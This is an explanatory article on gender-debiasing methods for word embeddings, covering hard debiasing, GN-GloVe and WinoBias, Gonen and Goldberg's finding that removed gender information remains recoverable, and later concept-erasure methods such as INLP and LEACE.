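# Critiques of the gender-debiasing methods in Jieyu Zhao's work

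## The debiasing methods and how they defined bias

Language software often represents words as lists of numbers called word embeddings. Embeddings learned from ordinary text carry gender stereotypes. For example, the numbers for "nurse" are closer to those for "she" than to those for "he", while the numbers for "programmer" are closer to those for "he". From 2016 on, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, published methods for removing such associations, which they called debiasing. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued that two of these methods, hard debiasing (2016) and GN-GloVe (2018), mostly hide gender bias rather than remove it. A year later, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues argued that NLP research on bias, including the 2018 work, seldom specifies what harm "bias" refers to.

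Jieyu Zhao, the lead author of GN-GloVe, is an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Southern California, where she runs the LIME lab, which studies how trustworthy large language models are. She earned her doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles, under Kai-Wei Chang, who co-wrote the GN-GloVe paper with her. Chang had also co-written the earlier paper on hard debiasing, in which Zhao was not involved as an author.

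### Word embeddings and the gender direction

Embeddings rely on the observation that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates this with counts from Wikipedia, where "digital" and "information" both often appear near "data" and "computer", while "cherry" appears near "pie". A word's counts form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per count. Embeddings used in practice are more compact, usually 50 to 1,000 numbers per word. GloVe, the program Zhao's team built on, fits those numbers to a table of how often each word occurs near each other word in a large body of text. It gives every word one fixed vector, whereas later language models compute a new vector for a word in each context.

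The usual measure of likeness between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(v, w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{\|v\|\,\|w\|}$$

The top of the fraction, the dot product, multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the two lengths stops frequent words, which have long vectors, from seeming similar to everything. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The cosine of "digital" and "information" is 0.996, and that of "cherry" and "information" is 0.018, using only the counts for "pie", "data" and "computer".

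Differences between vectors carry meaning too. In an embedding trained on Google News, the step from "woman" to "man" is close to the step from "queen" to "king". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) reported in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that it is also close to the step from "homemaker" to "computer programmer".

The line from "she" to "he" is the gender direction. Single word pairs are noisy ("man" is also an exclamation and a verb), so Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs, including she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John, and looked for what the differences within the pairs had in common. They used principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of points varies most. One line accounted for most of the variation, and they called it *g*.

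Everything that follows depends on the definition of bias they built on this line. With all vectors scaled to length one, the direct bias of a word *w* is its projection on the gender direction:

$$\vec{w} \cdot (\vec{he} - \vec{she})$$

A positive value is a lean towards "he", a negative value a lean towards "she", and at zero the word is equally close to both. For a whole embedding, the 2016 paper averages the size of the lean over a set *N* of words that are gender-neutral by definition:

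$$\text{DirectBias}_c = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{w \in N} |\cos(\vec{w}, g)|^c$$

The exponent *c* sets how strict the measure is. When *c* is 1, the measure averages 0.08 across 327 occupation words in the Google News embedding. The projections do track social stereotypes. They correlated at 0.51 with US crowd workers' ratings of occupations as stereotypically male or female, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in rank.

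### Hard debiasing

Hard debiasing is a repair applied to a finished embedding. It has four steps.

1. Sort the vocabulary. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to pick out 218 gender-specific words, such as "brother" and "businesswoman". They then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort from labelled examples, to extend the list across a vocabulary of 3 million. It ended at 6,449 words, and everything else counted as neutral.
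2. Find the gender direction *g* from the ten pairs.
3. Neutralize. Subtract from each neutral word's vector its component along *g*, then rescale the vector to length one. Take an invented two-number vector for "nurse", with −0.6 on the gender direction and 0.8 on everything else. Neutralizing turns (−0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8), and rescaling gives (0, 1).
4. Equalize. For pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", average away whatever distinguishes the two words apart from gender, and place them at equal distances on either side of zero along *g*. "Babysit", which had been much closer to "grandmother", is then equally far from both.

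To test the result, the team generated the 150 strongest she–he analogies from the embedding and asked crowd workers which ones reflected stereotypes. Debiasing reduced the stereotyped share from 19% to 6%. The original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to…" with "nurse", while the debiased one gave "physician". Scores on standard tests of embedding quality barely changed.

### WinoBias and gender-swapped training data

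Embeddings matter mainly as input to other software, so an embedding that looks unbiased is worth little if the software built on it behaves as before. Zhao's first contribution here was a way to check that behavior using coreference resolution, the task of deciding which person or thing in a text a pronoun or phrase refers to.

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a set of 3,160 test sentences covering 40 occupations. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) reprints one of them: "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." A second version replaces "he" with "she", and in both the pronoun refers to the physician. In the US labour statistics behind the test, women make up 38% of physicians and 95% of secretaries, so the "he" version is pro-stereotypical and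 the "she" version is anti-stereotypical. A system that relies on the stereotype will get the first right but link "she" to the secretary in the second.

That example is what the paper calls Type 1, because only knowledge of the world settles it. In Type 2 sentences, grammar also helps. If the secretary called the physician and told *him* something, "him" cannot be the secretary. A system passes WinoBias if it does equally well on pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences of both types. Zhao and colleagues point out that the test can show that a system is biased but not that it is free of bias, so passing is weak evidence. Other researchers later found faults in some of the test sentences.

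All three systems the team tried failed. The average gap between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 21.1 points of F1, a score out of 100 that combines how many of a system's links are correct with how many of the correct links it finds. The best system of the day, a neural network, scored 76.0 on pro-stereotypical Type 1 sentences and 49.4 on anti-stereotypical ones. WinoBias is still in use. In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) ran it on five language models with publicly available weights and measured accuracy gaps from 6.7 to 29.2 points.

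Part of the bias came from the training text. In OntoNotes, an annotated collection used to train coreference systems, over 80% of the entities that gendered pronouns refer to are male, and male mentions are more than twice as likely to include a job title. The team therefore made a second copy of the collection with the genders swapped. They first replaced names with codes, so that "John went to his house" could become "E1 went to her house". Crowd workers then rewrote gendered phrases for the opposite gender, and the team extracted replacement rules from the rewrites ("she" to "he", "mother" to "father") and applied them to the whole collection. Across the two copies, each occupation appears equally often with either gender, so a system trained on both can no longer use gender as a helpful clue but can still use the other clues in the text.

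With names coded and nothing else changed, the neural system's gap between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical Type 1 sentences was 21.3 points. Gender-swapped data alone reduced it to 5.9, hard-debiased embeddings alone to 7.9, and the two together to 1.1, too small to distinguish from chance. Compared with the untouched system, the score on anti-stereotypical sentences rose by about 13 points and the score on pro-stereotypical ones fell by about 12. Performance on ordinary OntoNotes text fell from 67.7 to 66.3.

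### GN-GloVe

Later in 2018, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues returned to embeddings in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* and identified two faults in hard debiasing. First, it relies on a classifier to separate gendered words from neutral ones, so the classifier's mistakes carry over into the vectors. This concern was reasonable, since the classifier's F-score was only about 0.63 out of 1 in the 2016 paper's cross-validation. Second, hard debiasing removes gender information entirely, although fields such as medicine and social science sometimes need it.

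Their answer was to train the embedding from scratch and steer gender into one known place. GN-GloVe (gender-neutral GloVe) splits each word's vector into two parts:

$$w = [w^{(a)};\, w^{(g)}]$$

The part $w^{(g)}$ is a single coordinate reserved for gender, and $w^{(a)}$ is all the rest. Anyone who wants a gender-neutral vector can delete the last number, and anyone who needs the gender information can keep it. To get gender to gather there, training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the vectors are from what the designers want:

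$$J = J_G + \lambda_d J_D + \lambda_e J_E$$

$J_G$ is the ordinary GloVe loss, which keeps the embedding useful. It is small when the dot product of two words' vectors, plus an adjustment for each word, matches the logarithm of how often the words occur near each other.

$J_D$ fills the reserved coordinate. It takes words that are male by definition ($\Omega_M$) and words that are female by definition ($\Omega_F$), and rewards distance between the two groups in that coordinate:

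$$J_D = -\Big\| \sum_{w \in \Omega_M} w^{(g)} - \sum_{w \in \Omega_F} w^{(g)} \Big\|_1$$

A second version pulls male words towards 1 and female words towards −1, with similar results on the quality tests.

$J_E$ cleans the other coordinates. For every neutral word (the set $\Omega_N$) it penalises the square of the projection on the gender direction $v_g$:

$$J_E = \sum_{w \in \Omega_N} \big(v_g^{T} w^{(a)}\big)^2$$

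Here $v_g$ is the average difference between male and female words in a list of pairs, and the program recomputes it at the start of each pass through the data. The weights $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_e$ were both 0.8.

$J_E$ adds a squared form of direct bias to the training objective. Because it is a penalty, it shrinks a word's gender component but doesn't necessarily bring it to zero, whereas hard debiasing subtracts that component exactly. Zhao and colleagues correctly say that GN-GloVe requires no separate classifier, but $J_E$ still depends on a list of neutral words, which they drew from definitions in WordNet, a lexical database.

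### GN-GloVe's results

The team trained plain GloVe and GN-GloVe on the 2017 English Wikipedia and applied hard debiasing to the plain version for comparison. They ran three tests of gender bias. The first measured the average projection of occupation words on he − she. The second used each embedding in the same neural coreference system on the Type 1 sentences of WinoBias. The third was a new test, SemBias, in which each item has four word pairs and the embedding is used to pick the one most analogous to he–she. The correct answer is the pair that differs in gender by definition (waiter–waitress). Of the other pairs, one reflects a stereotype (doctor–nurse) and two have nothing to do with gender (dog–cat, cup–lid).

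| Embedding | Average projection | WinoBias, pro | WinoBias, anti | WinoBias gap | SemBias, all 440 items | SemBias, 40 held-out items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.080 | 76.2 | 46.0 | 30.2 | 80.2% | 57.5% |
| GloVe with hard debiasing | 0.019 | 70.6 | 54.9 | 15.7 | 84.1% | 25% |
| GN-GloVe | 0.052 | 72.4 | 51.9 | 20.5 | 97.7% | 75% |
| GN-GloVe, gender coordinate dropped | – | 70.0 | 53.9 | 16.1 | – | – |

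Hard debiasing cut the average projection, the measure both methods target, by about three quarters, compared with 35% for GN-GloVe. It also left a smaller gap on WinoBias, though only slightly smaller once GN-GloVe's gender coordinate was removed. Neither embedding reduced the gap nearly as much as gender-swapped training data had, but those runs also replaced names with codes, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

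The case for GN-GloVe therefore rests on SemBias, where it was far better at distinguishing definitional word pairs from stereotyped ones. Its 97.7% score somewhat overstates this ability. SemBias crosses 22 definitional pairs with 20 stereotyped ones, and 20 of the 22 definitional pairs contain seed words that $J_D$ had pushed apart during training. On the 40 held-out items, which use the other two definitional pairs, GN-GloVe scored 75%, still well ahead of plain GloVe. Hard debiasing scored 25%, the same as guessing among four options. This would be expected if its classifier had labelled the words in those two pairs as neutral and the method had then removed their gender, which is the fault GN-GloVe was meant to fix. But two word pairs are too few to show how well either method generalises.

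GN-GloVe lost little performance on other tasks. Its scores fell about two points on standard analogy tests, rose slightly on most word similarity tests, and stayed almost the same on OntoNotes coreference.

### What counted as unbiased

Hard debiasing and GN-GloVe use different techniques but define bias in nearly the same way. According to Gonen and Goldberg, hard debiasing counts a neutral word as unbiased when it is equally distant from both members of every gendered pair. GN-GloVe's requirement is slightly weaker, that the word have no projection on the gender direction. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) write that methods based on principal component analysis, including hard debiasing, assume that bias lies in a low-dimensional subspace, a handful of directions out of hundreds.

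Bolukbasi and colleagues also recognized that neutral words could have biased associations with each other, which they called indirect bias. For example, "receptionist" lay closer to "softball" than to "football", apparently because "receptionist" and "softball" both lean female. They measured indirect bias as the fraction of two words' similarity that disappears when the gender component is removed from both. For "receptionist" and "softball" it was 67%. Hard debiasing removes the gender component from every neutral word, so afterward every pair of neutral words automatically scores zero. They acknowledged that they had no ground truth for indirect bias and offered an example instead. After debiasing, "receptionist" and "waitress" were no longer among the five occupations closest to the softball end of the scale from "softball" to "football", though "bookkeeper" stayed.

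These methods therefore counted a gender-neutral word as unbiased if it had no component along the gender direction, regardless of which words were near it. Gonen and Goldberg showed that the gender could be recovered largely from those neighbouring words.

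## Whether bias that can be recovered has been removed

Gonen and Goldberg accept that both methods did what their designers intended, and they call hard debiasing a "perfect solution" to the problem of removing the gender direction from neutral words. But they argue that a word's position on that direction lets researchers measure its gender association and does not determine it. "Nurse" leans female because of the contexts it appears in. Those contexts shape all of the few hundred numbers that represent the word, so removing one direction leaves most of the evidence of its gender association in place.

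### Why similar words stay together

The reason is partly arithmetic. For two neutral words *w* and *v* with vectors of length one, similarity splits into a part along the gender direction and a part from everything else:

$$w \cdot v = w_g v_g + w_\perp \cdot v_\perp$$

Here $w_g$ and $v_g$ are the two words' leans, and $w_\perp$ and $v_\perp$ are what remains of the vectors after the leans are removed. Hard debiasing deletes the first term. In the Google News embedding an occupation's lean averages 0.08, so for two typical occupations that term is about 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.006, on a scale where identical vectors score 1. Rescaling the vectors afterwards changes little. Most pairs of words therefore keep nearly the same similarity, "almost by definition", as Gonen and Goldberg put it.

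Words with the same stereotype therefore stay together. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Software that learns from examples can use this grouping without seeing any gendered words, because it will tend to apply what it learns about "receptionist" to "nurse". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that debiasing has mostly hidden the bias. The usual measure gives zero, so anyone who relies on it will think the embedding is neutral.

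An invented example with three numbers per word shows the effect. The first number is the word's position along the gender direction, with negative values towards "she". The vectors are (−0.5, 0.6, 0.6) for "nurse", (−0.4, 0.7, 0.6) for "receptionist" and (0.5, −0.6, 0.6) for "captain". Debiasing sets the first number of each to zero.

| Pair | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|
| nurse, receptionist | 0.990 | 0.997 |
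| nurse, captain | −0.258 | 0 |
| receptionist, captain | −0.263 | −0.077 |

All three words now have a direct bias of zero. "Captain" has moved somewhat closer to the other two, so the operation did have an effect, but "nurse" and "receptionist" are still almost identical. The second number is positive for both of them and negative for "captain". A rule that looks only at its sign sorts the words exactly as the deleted number did. (The leans here are much larger than real ones, so real similarities would move less.)

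This reasoning applies directly to hard debiasing, which edits finished vectors. GN-GloVe trains new vectors, and its definition does not guarantee any particular similarities between them. Gonen and Goldberg do not draw this distinction, but there is good reason to expect the same outcome, because GN-GloVe keeps the ordinary GloVe loss and its added penalty restricts neutral words along only one direction. If "nurse" and "receptionist" appear in similar contexts, training will still place them close together.

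Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, consider an embedding that reproduces its table of word co-occurrences perfectly. They prove that using projection to remove everything along the differences between chosen pairs, such as man–woman, is equivalent to training on text in which neutral words are equally associated with both members of each pair. The proof requires that nobody rescale the vectors first and that the method remove the full difference within every pair, not just the main direction those differences share. Hard debiasing as published meets neither condition. Even when both hold, the guarantee covers only the chosen pairs. A word that is neutral between "man" and "woman" may still be more closely associated with "policeman" than "policewoman", or the reverse, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may be why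 debiased words still cluster by gender.

### The experiments

Gonen and Goldberg tested the embeddings the two teams had released. They compared the hard-debiased Google News embedding with the original, and GN-GloVe with plain GloVe trained on the same text. For most tests they kept the 50,000 most frequent words and phrases, discarded any with capital letters, digits or punctuation, and removed the words each team had listed as gendered by definition. This left 26,189 words for hard debiasing and 47,698 for GN-GloVe. They measured a word's original bias as its projection on he − she in the untreated embedding.

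The clustering test used the 500 words that originally leaned most strongly towards "he" and the 500 that leaned most strongly towards "she". K-means, an algorithm that groups points by closeness, split the thousand words into two groups without being given gender labels. If the debiased vectors contained no information about gender, the groups would match the original leans for about half the words.

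In the second test, Gonen and Goldberg used a new measure of a word's bias, the share of its nearest neighbours that originally leaned male or female. They calculated the correlation between this share and the word's own original bias, where 1 would be a perfect match. They then repeated the test on the list of professions that both debiasing papers had used.

The last test measured whether a classifier could predict a word's original lean from its debiased vector. They took the 5,000 most biased words, half from each side, trained the classifier on 1,000 chosen at random, and tested it on the other 4,000. The classifier was a support vector machine (SVM) with an RBF kernel, which can separate two groups with a curved boundary as well as a straight one.

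| Test | Google News, original | Google News, hard-debiased | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy, 1,000 words | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation of original bias with biased neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Same correlation, professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy, 4,000 unseen words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

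Every figure falls after debiasing, but not by much. Random guessing would score 50% on the classification test, so hard debiasing removed about a fifth of the classifier's advantage over guessing, and GN-GloVe removed about a twentieth. In the clustering test, GN-GloVe did better than hard debiasing. The classifier is a better measure of the remaining gender information because it is trained to predict gender, while k-means finds the most compact split, whether or not that split matches gender.

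*Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) repeated the clustering test on three Dutch embeddings and found that hard debiasing lowered accuracy by at most 0.006. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, applied hard debiasing to GloVe vectors and found a clustering accuracy of only 62.1% on the 1,000 most biased words, not far above chance. But a low clustering score does not show that the gender information is gone. Dawkins (2021), in *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection*, trained a classifier on hard-debiased GloVe vectors and recovered the original gender lean of 94.6% of words.

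### The association tests

Gonen and Goldberg's remaining experiment used the word embedding association test (WEAT), which Aylin Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017. It asks whether one set of words, such as career terms, is closer to male names than another set, such as family terms. For each word *w*, with male names *X* and female names *Y*, the test computes

$$s(w, X, Y) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \cos(w, x) - \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y} \cos(w, y)$$

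The effect size is the difference between the two sets' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores across all the words. It cannot exceed 2. To judge significance, the test shuffles the words between the sets many times. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that give an association at least as strong as the observed one.

Gonen and Goldberg ran three versions: career against family, mathematics against arts, and science against arts. They used first names because the debiasing methods already handle words such as "girl" and "brother" well. After hard debiasing the p-values were 0, 0.00016 and 0.0467. For GN-GloVe they were 0.00008, 0.00031 and 0.0064. All six are below the usual threshold of 0.05, though one only just. (The slides for a lecture, Gonen (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, put all the associations below 0.0005, which does not match the paper's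 science–arts figures.)

The 2019 paper reports no results from before debiasing, so it shows that associations remained but not how much they had changed. Wang and colleagues compare associations before and after debiasing in embeddings trained on Wikipedia. The table lists their effect sizes and marks statistically significant associations with an asterisk.

| Embedding | Career–family | Mathematics–arts | Science–arts |
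|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 1.81* | 0.55 | 0.88* |
| GloVe with hard debiasing | 1.55* | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| GN-GloVe | 1.82* | 1.21* | 1.02* |
| GN-GloVe, gender coordinate dropped | 1.76* | 1.43* | 1.02* |

These results are more favorable to hard debiasing than the 2019 paper was, and much less favorable to GN-GloVe. Hard debiasing nearly eliminated the science–arts association, while GN-GloVe slightly strengthened it and produced a significant mathematics–arts association where plain GloVe had none.

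However, WEAT is the least reliable of the measures. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that it can find bias in words that have none if the male and female terms differ in frequency. It is also easy to manipulate by changing the gendered terms. "Door" comes out as more male than "curtain" when the terms are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "man" and "woman", both times with the maximum effect size of 2. The effect is that large because each set contains only one word, whereas Gonen and Goldberg used eight per set. Their other experiments do not depend on WEAT.

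### The gender coordinate in GN-GloVe

GN-GloVe reserves one coordinate for gender, which users who want neutral vectors are supposed to delete. Zhao and colleagues showed that "housekeeper" and "doctor" lean in different directions on that coordinate, so a classifier with access to it would recover gender easily. This could have undermined the critique, because recovering gender from a coordinate meant to hold it would not be evidence against the method.

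Gonen and Goldberg do not state whether they deleted the gender coordinate. Their paper describes using the vectors without it, so they clearly knew how the method was supposed to work. Their clustering accuracy of 85.6% also suggests that they deleted it. Dawkins got a similar 85.3% without the coordinate, using 1,500 words, while Wang and colleagues got 100% with it on the 1,000 most biased words. But Wang and colleagues also got 99.7% without it, so this is only a hint.

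Dawkins followed the 2019 design, deleted the gender coordinate, and still recovered the original gender lean of strongly biased words with 99.4% accuracy using an RBF-kernel SVM. A linear SVM, which can only draw a straight boundary, reached 99.1%. The other coordinates, which were supposed to be neutral, therefore contain nearly all the information about which way these words leaned, and a simple classifier can recover it.

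Gonen and Goldberg nevertheless called debiasing during training a step forward and said they believed it was the right approach, in contrast to repairing a finished embedding. They objected that Zhao's team had paired it with the same inadequate definition of bias. The results so far show no advantage from acting earlier. Dawkins recovered more gender information from GN-GloVe than from hard-debiased GloVe, though both were based on the same Wikipedia text. This may be because GN-GloVe removes the gender component incompletely, and it does not rule out better methods that also act during training.

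### What a recovered label contains

The classifier predicts only which gender a word leaned toward before debiasing. Strictly speaking, the experiments show that the number the methods removed was redundant, since its sign can be predicted from the rest of the vector. Whether that amounts to bias depends on why the rest of the vector predicts the sign.

Some of the reasons are harmless. Gonen and Goldberg list the words that lean most strongly female or male in the Google News embedding. The female words are "petite", "mums", "bra", "breastfeeding" and "sassy", and the male words are "rookie", "burly", "hero", "training camp" and "journeyman". "Mums" is female by definition, so the filter should have removed it. "Bra" and "breastfeeding" have meanings linked to women. Further down, the female list includes "watercolors" and "sew", and the male list includes "teammates" and "knee surgery".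 Several of the male words come from sports news. An algorithm can separate "knee surgery" from "watercolors" by topic alone, and an embedding has to allow this to be of much use.

Bolukbasi and colleagues warned in 2016 that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male but are similar for reasons unrelated to gender. One of their stated goals was to preserve associations within stereotyped categories, such as words about fashion or football. Some of what Gonen and Goldberg count as leftover bias is therefore meaning that hard debiasing was supposed to keep. Their tests also used the words that lean most strongly male or female. The 1,000 words in the clustering test are the most extreme 4% of the hard-debiasing vocabulary, and the 5,000 in the classifier test are the most extreme 19%, so high accuracy on them does not show that an ordinary word's lean is equally easy to recover.

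This objection applies less to the professions test, because it compares job titles with other job titles. Hard debiasing also lowered the neighbour correlation most on this test, from 0.747 to 0.606. Still, some job titles are close because of their ordinary meanings. "Nurse" belongs near "caregiver" regardless of gender, although its closeness to "receptionist" is harder to justify.

Dawkins provides the best evidence that stereotypes survive, and not just topics. Dawkins tested 32 adjectives that writers tend to apply to women, such as "lovely", "prudish" and "hysterical". In plain GloVe, these adjectives were closer to explicitly female words ("she", "mother") than to male ones by 0.069 on the cosine scale, and closer to stereotypically female occupations ("librarian", "hairdresser") than to male ones ("lawyer", "architect") by 0.064. Hard debiasing reduced the first gap to zero, and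 GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate reduced it to almost zero. The second gap was still 0.047 after hard debiasing and 0.066 in GN-GloVe. Some of this gap may also reflect ordinary meaning, since people expect nannies to be gentle, but nothing about a librarian's work makes "hysterical" a fitting description. As Gonen and Goldberg's argument implies, the methods almost or entirely removed the adjectives' link to gendered words but left the link between stereotyped words largely intact.

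### Who saw it first

Bolukbasi and colleagues had made the central point before 2019, in a thought experiment about indirect bias. If someone deleted every gendered pair of words from an embedding, along with words such as "beard" and "uterus", "receptionist" would still be closer to "softball" than to "football". The gender association would remain even though there was no gender direction left to measure.

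Gonen and Goldberg acknowledge this in a footnote. They object that the 2016 paper treats indirect bias mostly as a nuance, does not measure its extent before and after debiasing, and offers no method for dealing with it. The objection is largely fair. Bolukbasi and colleagues did aim to reduce such associations, and they conclude that hard debiasing significantly reduces indirect bias, but their only evidence is the softball–football example. Their formula for indirect bias could not have revealed the problem either. In the three-word example above, the similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist" rises slightly when the gender component is removed, so the formula, which counts only lost similarity, would attribute none of their similarity to gender. Gonen and Goldberg added a way of looking for gender that does not rely on the direction the methods had removed, and they showed that the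 effect is widespread.

### The résumé classifier

In their 2019 paper, Gonen and Goldberg argue that it matters if gender is recoverable, but they do not test their reasons. They dismiss stereotyped analogies as "party tricks" and say that discrimination is more likely to come from software that links one implicitly gendered word to another. For example, a résumé-sorting program trained on past decisions that favoured men could learn to prefer male candidates from stereotypical cues in the text, even without being told anyone's gender. Zhao and colleagues had also written about résumé filters, but their concern was a system that picks up gender from a candidate's name.

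The SVM experiment is the closest the paper comes to this scenario. It shows that, after debiasing, a program can still learn a gendered pattern from some words and apply it to others, as the résumé program would have to do. But the researchers trained the SVM on gender labels, whereas a résumé program would learn from hiring decisions and would pick up a gendered pattern only to the extent that it helped predict them. The program could also learn directly from words that appear often in the résumés, such as "softball", whatever embedding it used. The experiment therefore shows that a classifier could pick up these cues, and Gonen and Goldberg claim little more than that when they write that such classifiers would have "ample opportunities" to do so. Two years later, Dawkins observed that researchers had assumed indirect bias was undesirable without yet understanding well how it affects applications.

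## Later removal methods and their effect in applications

Gonen and Goldberg's experiments led other researchers to seek vectors from which no classifier could predict gender. Setting neutral words to zero on the gender direction did not meet this goal if a classifier could still recover their original lean from the other numbers. This work became part of a field called concept erasure, in which researchers try to remove one kind of information from vectors while keeping the rest. The field now deals largely with the vectors that language models compute internally.

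### Frequency and neighbours

Two methods from 2020 kept the gender direction but tried to correct what hard debiasing had missed. Wang and colleagues suspected that word frequency distorts this direction. They duplicated the sentences containing "boy" in a training text and retrained GloVe. The length of the difference vector between "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman", although "boy" still appeared in the same contexts.

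Their method, Double-Hard Debias, therefore removes a frequency-related direction before applying hard debiasing. To find this direction, the program takes the main directions along which the most biased words vary and tries removing each in turn. After each removal, it applies hard debiasing and repeats the clustering test on the 1,000 most biased words. It then selects the direction whose removal gives the lowest clustering accuracy.

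Clustering accuracy fell to 55.5%, from 62.1% with hard debiasing alone. This is weak evidence, because the direction to remove was chosen to minimise that score on the same words. WinoBias provides better evidence, with a gap on Type 1 sentences of 7.7 points, compared with 19.7 for hard debiasing. But the association of career and family words with male and female names hardly changed (an effect size of 1.53, against 1.55). The team also did not train a classifier to recover gender.

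Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020), in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, went after the neighbours directly. Their method is called RAN, for repulsion, attraction and neutralization. For each neutral word it searches for a new vector $w_d$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$F(w_d) = \tfrac{1}{8}F_r + \tfrac{6}{8}F_a + \tfrac{1}{8}F_n$$

The repulsion term $F_r$ is the average absolute cosine between the word's new vector and the vectors of those among its 100 nearest neighbours that seem close because of gender. The attraction term $F_a$ grows as the new vector moves away from the old one, which protects the word's meaning. The neutralization term $F_n$ measures how strongly the word leans along the gender direction.

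RAN uses Bolukbasi and colleagues' formula for indirect bias to decide which neighbours to push away, with a threshold of 5% of the similarity. Kumar and colleagues also built a metric from this formula, roughly the share of a word's neighbours whose indirect bias exceeds the threshold. The metric was 0.038 for GloVe, 0.015 after hard debiasing, 0.052 for GN-GloVe and 0.006 for RAN.

However, that formula can miss pairs such as "nurse" and "receptionist", as the earlier three-word example showed. This probably explains why RAN did little to reduce recoverability. Dawkins could still use the RAN vectors of strongly biased words to predict, with 96.0% accuracy, whether the words had originally leaned male or female.

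### Iterative nullspace projection

Gonen and Goldberg helped propose the next method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) uses the he–she direction only to label words as leaning male or female. INLP then learns from the data which directions predict these labels.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label. Such a classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a weight and adds up the results, so with two groups it uses a single direction, *u*.
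2. Project that direction out of every vector. If *u* has length one, *x* becomes $x - (x \cdot u)\,u$. The classifier now gives every word the same score. (The vectors that a classifier's weights turn into zero form its nullspace, hence the name.)
3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors. It has to find a different direction.
4. Repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

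The team ran 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe vectors, using 7,500 male-leaning words, 7,500 female-leaning words and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier's accuracy in telling male from female words fell from 100% to 49.3%. In a separate comparison, linear accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP and 80.7% after removing ten directions taken from hand-picked pairs such as woman–man. This supports Gonen and Goldberg's claim that gender information extends well beyond the obvious word pairs.

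A small neural network, which can combine the numbers in more complicated ways, still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after INLP. Among professions, the correlation between a word's original bias and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that part of the remaining correlation may be harmless, since "chemist" will stay near other scientific words that originally leaned male.

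### What a linear guarantee covers

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, along the difference between the two groups' average vectors, blocks linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changes the other words' vectors less.

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why. A linear classifier can gain nothing from a set of vectors *X* about a label *Z* exactly when every group has the same average vector:

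$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = \text{female}] = \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = \text{male}]$$

A linear classifier's average score for a group equals the score it would give the group's average vector. If two groups have the same average vector, they therefore get the same average score. The usual training losses are convex, so spreading scores around an average never lowers the expected loss. The classifier therefore cannot achieve a lower expected loss than one that gives every word the same score.

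Their method, LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

Here *W* rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, *P* picks out the direction in which the groups' averages differ, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. With two groups, LEACE removes at most one direction.

The guarantee has three gaps. First, it does not cover non-linear classifiers. Suppose each vector is a single number, with female words at −2 and 2 and male words at −1 and 1. Both groups average zero, so the condition holds, but a rule based on distance from zero sorts every word correctly.

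The proof also covers only training loss, not other measures of success. In the same example, a cutoff at 1.5 sorts three of the four values correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about ranking, where a linear score can remain informative when the group averages are equal.

Finally, the averages cover the whole dataset, so men and women may have the same average vector overall but different averages among nurses. A classifier could then still tell male nurses from female nurses.

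### Non-linear erasure

To stop non-linear classifiers from recovering gender, a method has to match the groups' whole distributions, not just their averages. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) do this in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* with LEOPARD, which learns a projection that makes the male and female groups as hard to distinguish as possible. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep.

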